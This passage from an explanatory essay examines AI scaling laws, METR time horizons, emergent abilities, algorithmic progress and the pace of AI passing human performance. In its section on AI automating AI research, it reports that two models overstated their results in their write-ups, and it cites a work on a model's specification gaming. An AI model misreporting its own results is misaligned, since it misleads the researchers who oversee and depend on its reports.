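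*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, kept the formula but reconstructed the data behind it and got new numbers: a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. On these figures, Chinchilla was 0.16 above the floor rather than 0.25, so there was less left to gain from scaling. Gros still cited both original papers as basic references in 2025.

Outsiders know less about the newest models. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. That call suggests that such figures are still mostly private. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. In the table, it falls from 6.9 for Chinchilla to 6.1 with ten times the parameters and data. The drop seems small for a hundred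 times the computation, but the loss alone doesn't measure how much more useful the larger model would be.

### Playing strength

Games measure ability more directly, by who wins. According to Gros, when two trained models differ only in size, each one's share of their combined performance roughly equals its share of their combined parameters. In a game, a model with ten million parameters should then score ten points for every one scored by a model with one million. That ratio corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points, so each tenfold increase in size should add 400 Elo points.

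Gains were somewhat smaller in the experiments behind the rule. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained more than 2,000 small versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.88 in one game and 0.87 in the other. A model with ten times the parameters therefore has odds of about 7.5 to one of beating the smaller model, an advantage of about 350 Elo points. For training computation the power was 0.55, so ten times the computation gives odds of only 3.5 to one, or 220 points. Earlier results for Hex imply about 520 points for ten times the computation, so gains may differ a lot between games or designs.

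These results are both logarithmic and multiplicative. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 350 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by 7.5. A thousandfold increase therefore adds 1,050 points and raises the odds of beating the original model to about 420 to one.

The pattern ends at perfect play, because more parameters cannot help a Connect Four program win once it makes no mistakes. It can also reverse earlier. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that programs for checkers and Oware, a board game played with seeds, improved with size up to a point and then got worse. In both games, many different openings lead to a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions recur often in training. The larger networks became better at these positions, which matter little, but worse at the more important early ones. Oware programs trained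 with different settings reached higher ratings, so the games themselves did not set the limit.

### Long tasks

Most work has no opponent, but much of it has many steps. If a task has n steps, and a system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

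If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the system complete tasks about ten times as long.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models both the plan and the facts needed for a long but simple task, so that the models only had to carry it out. Larger models completed many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. But the steps were not independent, because models made more errors when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. Making the models larger did not fix this problem, but models that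 reasoned before answering did not have it.

METR's time horizon measures task length in hours of human work rather than in steps. METR fits an S-curve relating an AI agent's success rate on software tasks to the time skilled people take to do them. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%.

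The first five figures in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information about METR's November 2026 update.

| Model | Released | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
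| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, so task length grows tenfold in a year. At the earlier rate of seven months, it would grow a little over threefold.

The longest measurements are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and relied on estimates for the others. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title ends "and are getting harder to measure".

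Some multiples of task length are also harder to achieve than others of the same size. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

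METR's chart also plots task length against release dates, so it doesn't show what scale alone contributes. A rough calculation suggests that scale cannot explain the whole rise. Suppose a model's error rate per step falls in proportion to the part of its loss above the floor. By Hoffmann's formula, a hundred times the computation halves that part, and so doubles the length of task the model can complete. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about nine doublings, which would require about 10¹⁸ times as much computation. No developer has come near that increase. Either errors on tasks fall much faster than the loss does, or much of the gain came from better methods. One such method, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for reaching the right result. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's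 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Is failure really a matter of accumulated slips?

The formula pⁿ assumes that failures are chance slips, equally likely at every step. The evidence only partly fits this assumption. METR gives each agent six attempts at a task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task near its horizon, it would succeed on all six attempts for only one task in 64. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Many failures therefore seem to come from something specific that the model cannot do.

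Results from real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents made errors at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A success rate of 46% on the shorter tasks would become 21% on the longer ones, and 23% would become 5%. The actual rates on the longer tasks were 35% and 13%, so success fell less with length than a constant error rate would predict. Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

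This affects how much greater reliability can help. If a model fails a third of its tasks because it lacks some skill, it would still fail that third even if it never made a random slip.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam concludes from such company data that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, whereas extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

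Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast, so the same task would count as much shorter inside a company. The 80% standard also makes a large difference. If a quarter of an organisation's tasks are beyond an agent for reasons unrelated to length, it will fall short of 80% on tasks of almost any length, even if it often completes tasks that take a day. But Naam is right that success on tidy tasks with automatic scoring doesn't carry over fully to real work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

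### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. In one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Wei's team called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If many abilities are like this, a smooth fall in loss would be little help in predicting what the next model can do.

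Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets credit only if all five are right. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement seems like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. Larger tests also helped, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions and appear to have no ability.

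The reply shows that developers could often have predicted an ability by using a finer measure. The sudden gains still matter, because many real tasks require a fully correct result. For example, a program with one wrong character may not run.

The scoring rule also does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same loss. On some tasks, however, all the models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain threshold. The threshold remained when the researchers used continuous scores, so the scoring rule could not have produced it.

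A model's overall error can fall smoothly even if it gains individual skills suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly, starting with those that come up most often. A larger model has room for more skills. If the nth most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/n^1.34, learning ten times as many skills reduces the error from missing skills to 46% of what it was. Hoffmann's formula gives the same reduction for ten times the parameters. The error curve is smooth because it adds up a huge number of small jumps, and most of the later ones involve skills that rarely come up.

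Experiments with AlphaZero give this idea some support. Neumann and Gros found in 2024 that AlphaZero programs learned to judge common positions better than rare ones, even though the common ones were harder to work out by calculation. But accuracy declined gradually as positions became rarer, with no sharp line between learned and unlearned ones. They suggest this is because board positions, unlike the skills in the theory, are not independent of one another.

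Zhang and Sui (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective*, derive a similar curve without assuming separate skills. In their mathematical model, each artificial neuron contributes little but noise until it has responded to enough examples, and then improves quickly. Some neurons respond to far more examples than others, so they improve at different times, and the average loss falls smoothly toward a floor. They did not fit the model to real networks, so it shows only that more than one mechanism could produce the same curve. A scaling law that predicts the average loss well may therefore fail to predict when a particular ability, including a dangerous one, will appear.

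### Adding in one measure, multiplying in another

Each tenfold increase in computation improves a model's loss by less than the one before. In games, each increase adds about the same number of Elo points until play is nearly perfect, so Elo grows logarithmically with computation. The same increase multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about the same factor each time, and the length of task a model can complete may grow similarly.

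The choice of measure also affects whether parameters and data reinforce each other. In Hoffmann's formula, their effects on loss add. Suppose again that the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to the part of its loss above the floor. Starting from Chinchilla, ten times the parameters would lengthen its tasks by 22%, and ten times the data would lengthen them by 46%. Doing both would lengthen them by 99%, more than the 68% sum of the separate gains, because removing one source of error lengthens tasks more when the other source is already small.

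The growth in METR's time horizons already gives reason to doubt the assumption behind these percentages, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Whenever errors from separate sources add up and the length of task a model can complete depends inversely on their total, reducing one kind of error makes reducing the others more valuable. The same model's inputs are then additive in their effect on error rate and multiplicative in their effect on task length.

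## Has AI progress come from scale or from new algorithms?

Growth in model size and training data explains only part of the rise in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, so better methods probably explain much of the rest. People who say that AI needs new algorithms may mean only that developers have to keep improving their methods, as they do every year. Others mean that today's systems will never reach human-like intelligence without one particular discovery that is still missing. Researchers can measure yearly improvement, at least roughly, but they can only infer a missing discovery from what models still do badly.

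### How much do methods improve each year?

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated it with the capability scale they had built from benchmark scores, on which capability rises with the logarithm of training computation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the number of operations in training, k is the return on extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because all the models in a generation use the same methods. For the best models of each period, the estimated b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

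The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half of the total. This estimate depends heavily on which models are used to calculate k.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Capability added by ten times the computation | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5-fold |
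| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20-fold |

If extra computation adds little capability, methods must account for more of the total gain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50 for progress in methods, where 1 would mean no progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth that labour and capital do not explain. Any gain that computation does not explain then counts as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training data.

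Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including training after the text-prediction stage, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

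GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, so a model trained with just under Anthropic's figure used at most five times as much. If methods improved sixfold a year, they became about 200 times as efficient in the three years after GPT-4's release. That gain would account for about three quarters of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better methods.

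### Some methods work better at larger scale

A single figure such as "sixfold a year" assumes that a better method saves the same share of computation in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved less than half of the computation. Their gains also overlapped. If they had been independent, multiplying them would have made a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an older one, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

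The transformer was the main exception. It replaced the LSTM, an earlier network design that reads a text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that the early transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. They attributed a further factor of 3.7 at that scale to the finding by Hoffmann's team that parameters and data should grow together, and a factor of 2.6 to all the other inventions they counted. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the transformer accounts for 72% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

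Ho and colleagues used a formula in which ten times the computation adds the same amount of capability whatever the method, which makes methods and computation additive. If the transformer also raises the return on computation, the two are multiplicative. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had too little data to test it.

An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that changes in the returns to scale were negligible. It relied on published results from hundreds of models, and because newer models generally have both better methods and larger budgets, the effects of the two are hard to separate. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues avoid that problem, but they used models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the ones to which the results are applied. They also may not have found the best settings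 for the LSTM at every size. Their total leaves unexplained a factor of about 6.5 in the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier analysis estimated for 2012 to 2023.

If the gains do grow with scale, measured progress can continue after invention stops. Suppose that developers use the same design every year, a transformer with one later improvement, and only make it larger. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at a constant factor of two, so by that measure there is no progress. Part of what analysts record as steady algorithmic progress may therefore be the transformer's advantage, introduced in 2017, growing with scale.

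Progress in methods would also slow if computation stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough computation to use them. In that case, AI systems that invented excellent methods overnight would have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit.

### Better models with the same prediction error

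Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. This training happens after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and it improves the model without lowering its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared several models' pretraining loss with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and IT之家 gives the figures.

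| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was a much larger model and predicted text best, yet it scored below both reasoning models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own figures show little improvement in pretraining over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Pretraining improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onward. The apparent slowdown may be partly a measurement artefact, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens and tested them on a small sample.

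These comparisons show that progress since GPT-4 came from more than making the same kind of model larger. Reasoning training was a new method, but scale still mattered, because much of the method's value was that it gave developers something else to scale up. The training uses reinforcement learning, which takes a great deal of computation because a model may write out a very long attempt at a problem and learn only whether the final answer was right.

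### The case for a missing discovery

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this question with Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in the size of computers would transform everything, because they were already so large. He expected the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out".

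Sutskever's main evidence is that models learn much less from each example than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly ten thousand times as many words, and newer models train on more. Sutskever grants that a teenager knows far less than a model but thinks the teenager understands what they know more deeply. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He would expect a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours to have the better career.

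Evolution might explain the difference, since hundreds of millions of years of selection have prepared children's brains for seeing and moving. Sutskever accepts this for vision, and this may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. I find this suggestive but not decisive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities to handle space, quantity and language. Students also have teachers and textbooks that pick out the most useful examples.

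Sutskever suspects that part of the answer is what AI researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas simple reinforcement learning gives no feedback until the game ends. He thinks emotions may play this role in people, and describes a man who took hours to choose his socks after losing his emotions to brain damage. But he also said that a value function would only make learning faster, and that anything a system can do with one can be done without one. He declined to describe the deeper principle he had in mind. He conceded that human neurons may compute more than researchers assume, in which case hardware would explain part of the gap. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

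Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, goes further in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple general learning algorithm, that language models do not use it, and that somebody will eventually work it out. He expects that once such a system does anything impressive, making it superhuman could take as little as 30 person-years of further research and not much computation. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, whom Patel also interviewed in 2025, focuses on the goals that guide the brain's learning. Developers train models toward a few simple goals, such as predicting the next token, while evolution may have given the brain many specific goals, which different regions pursue at different ages. If Marblestone is right, AI may lack many ingredients, which researchers could find one at a time, without a single breakthrough like the one Byrnes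 expects.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* said in 2025 that something was missing from AI, though it was getting harder to name what. It asked whether the remaining work would involve flashes of insight or only a long grind, after which nobody could point to the key idea.

### The case against

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that researchers had already made the important discovery, a network design that keeps improving with size. More sophisticated behaviour would then emerge as they enlarged it, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. Gwern reasoned that a model trained to predict text first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then facts. After these easy gains, it can reduce its error further only by following an argument or working out what a character would do. On this view, removing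 the small error that remains may require most of what we call thinking.

In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a related point, which he called the "bitter lesson": general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of a task. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* applies the lesson to language models and credits scale for every major gain from GPT-2 to GPT-6. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows that this claim is too strong. Sutton's lesson is about which algorithms succeed, and reasoning training, which can use almost any amount of computation, is a good example of one that has.

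Progress since Sutskever's interview has favoured the case for scaling. He had described models that fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. Less than a year later, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. Nobody announced a new principle of learning in that time. If a missing discovery limits current systems, the limit lies well beyond what many people expected in 2025.

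These results do not close the gap in data efficiency, but developers can get around it wherever they can produce more data. Mathematics is ideal because a computer can check millions of attempted proofs. Developers cannot produce more data in this way about a particular company's habits or a field with only a few expensive experiments. The missing discovery may be necessary for AI to learn such things as quickly as people do, but not for it to surpass people at a lot of intellectual work.

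### Can AI find the algorithms itself?

The disagreement would matter less if AI systems could invent better methods, because they might supply whatever is missing. The research group Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

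Models do much better when they have a clear score to improve. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave an agent 11,000 hours of processor time to find the best mix of data for training a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mix that people had chosen after more than 200,000 processor hours of experiments. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable cut the record time for training an image-recognition network by 7.6%, from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also got real improvements from agents, but many were small adjustments to constants. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, he said they were not yet ground-breaking research.

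Gains on small models may not hold at larger scale. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which a weak model had to teach a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the ability the stronger model could have shown. Nine copies of Claude then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But the models in the experiment had at most 4 billion parameters, and when Anthropic tried the winning method on Claude Sonnet 4, it made no significant difference. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that looks mediocre in a small test might be excellent in a large one. An agent that can run only small tests would discard it.

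Open-ended research is even harder for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both resulting papers. AI can evidently contribute to the yearly improvement in methods, but there is much less evidence that it can make a discovery as important as the transformer, which few human researchers have done either.

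### Are the companies speeding up?

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it examined whether AI was speeding up its research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises its report. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to correct or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computation. The company concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research overall.

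Google's leaders sounded more confident. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in the same week that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that such self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models. By then Google had released several models after Argon, so he may have seen newer evidence. The statements also concern slightly different questions, because AI can do much of the work on a new model without making the whole process much faster if researchers still spend their time waiting for experiments to run. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Big Technology that the whole industry is short of computation and that "we are pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement (*Far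 from RSI?*).

METR found a clearer effect at Anthropic. In November 2026, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Its finding is stronger than an outside estimate because it had access to internal data and interviewed employees, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

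### Would a decisive algorithm show up as a kink?

If AI went through a change like the one Yudkowsky suspects in the ancestors of humans, we might expect its capability to rise suddenly above the earlier trend without a matching rise in computation. Reasoning training is the obvious recent candidate for such a change. Ho and colleagues found that capability growth increased from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, but the increase began in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. Their method also falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations where progress was steady.

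Reasoning training may have been too small an advance to produce an obvious break. Ho and Berg (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. With a k of 0.168, that adds 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the usual rate. Scores on individual tests changed much more sharply. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in an American mathematics contest and that o1 solved 74%. Shulman had said that a sharp break would move him toward Yudkowsky's view. This looks like one, but he had in mind a discovery much bigger than the transformer, and by these estimates reasoning training was smaller than that.

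The transformer may not have caused a sudden change in the pace of AI progress either. Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 processors, and Patel points out that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it with more and more computation. Its advantage grew with scale, so its benefits arrived over several years as budgets rose and could look like smooth progress on a chart, even though it is one of the most important inventions in AI.

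The sharpest recent jump came in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* calculates from its benchmark scores that task length rose from about 12 hours to 87 in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this was a single model and that the jump may reflect an unusually large increase in training computation. METR's later finding makes a lasting acceleration more likely, but outsiders cannot tell whether a particular discovery caused it. McCandlish said Anthropic did not disclose exactly what was driving the speedup, partly because doing so could show competitors how to achieve it.

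A future discovery could produce a sharper kink than the transformer did, because developers already have the computers to use it at full scale. Suppose nobody had found the transformer until 2023, and developers had then switched to it all at once. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, training would have become 352 times as efficient. That is a jump of about 1 unit on the scale Ho and colleagues use, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

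## How fast has AI passed from ordinary to the best human performance?

If ordinary people and Einstein are as close together as in Yudkowsky's drawing, a steadily improving AI should take a long time to reach the ordinary level and then very little time to reach the best. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked up when programs reached each level at particular tasks. In most cases, AI took decades to get from the ordinary level to the best, which is why Alexander came to doubt the drawing.

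### Games and photographs

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | AlphaStar, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses Elo ratings for its start and end points. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. By the usual formula, the odds in his favor against a beginner would be about 160,000 to one. The first complete chess program, from 1957, probably played at beginner level, though the evidence for its rating is a diagram without sources. Deep Blue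 beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating. The paper therefore uses 2006 as the end point, when Rybka reached 2,902.

By 2020, the best chess program had 3,558 points. Programs gained about 43 points a year inside the human range and 47 a year beyond it, so progress did not slow when they passed the best humans. At 43 points a year, a program would take 32 years to go from the average player's level to Carlsen's.

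A reader of *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* suggested why progress was so even. Early programs examined every sequence of moves up to a certain depth. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions, so when computer speed grows exponentially, search depth grows at a steady rate. With these logarithmic returns, programs took half a century to cross the human range.

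Go programs improved slowly for decades, then quickly passed the best human players. Grace (2020) dates the first program to 1968 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. In 1997, the best program needed a head start of 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old. According to Alexander, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

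AlphaGo combined a new method with a lot of computing power. It used neural networks to judge positions, which let it avoid spending time on hopeless moves, and it ran on about 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 graphics processors, though the version that beat Ke Jie needed only a single machine. The early decades of computer Go suggest that human ability varies widely, while the last step suggests that professionals and champions are close together.

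StarCraft is another case of a wide range (Korzekwa 2020 gives the dates). ImageNet favours a narrow range, since AI Impacts (2020) reports that AI crossed it in three years, but that range ran from a person who had not practised the categories to one who had.

### Practice, talent and the choice of tasks

A chess beginner and a world champion differ in years of practice as well as in talent, whereas Yudkowsky's drawing compares brains. If everyone studied chess full-time for ten years, the weakest players would be much better than beginners, and programs would have needed less time to get from the weakest to the best. So the 49 years are good evidence that chess performance varies widely, but weaker evidence that human brains do.

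The choice of tasks also matters. Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance. Nobody organises one for adding up long columns of numbers, because machines would win easily. A record based on such contests will therefore leave out many of the tasks on which machines went most quickly from ordinary to the best human performance. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project to extend the record, found that researchers had tested programs only against experts on some tasks, so nobody knows when those programs passed ordinary people.

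The other tasks listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* are draughts and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The historical record therefore consists of board games, one video game and image recognition. None of these is much like the science Einstein is famous for.

### Forecasting

Predicting world events is closer to general reasoning, and researchers have measured how well both ordinary people and the best forecasters do it. They use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

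*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports scores from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasts with people's. Lower scores are better. The general public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.096. The best models of 2024 scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast for some questions. A year earlier, on different questions, GPT-4 had done no better than if it had answered 50% every time.

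The public's forecasts score 0.129 better than always answering 50%, and only 0.025 worse than superforecasters' forecasts. On this scale, ordinary people are close to the best, as in Yudkowsky's drawing. The gap looks larger when measured by how far ahead people can forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away, a fivefold difference.

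In forecasting, AI crossed this range in about two years. *ForecastBench* (2024) found that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, found that its professional forecasters were ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a probable tie. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants.

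Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the July result compared new models with human forecasts from 2024. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

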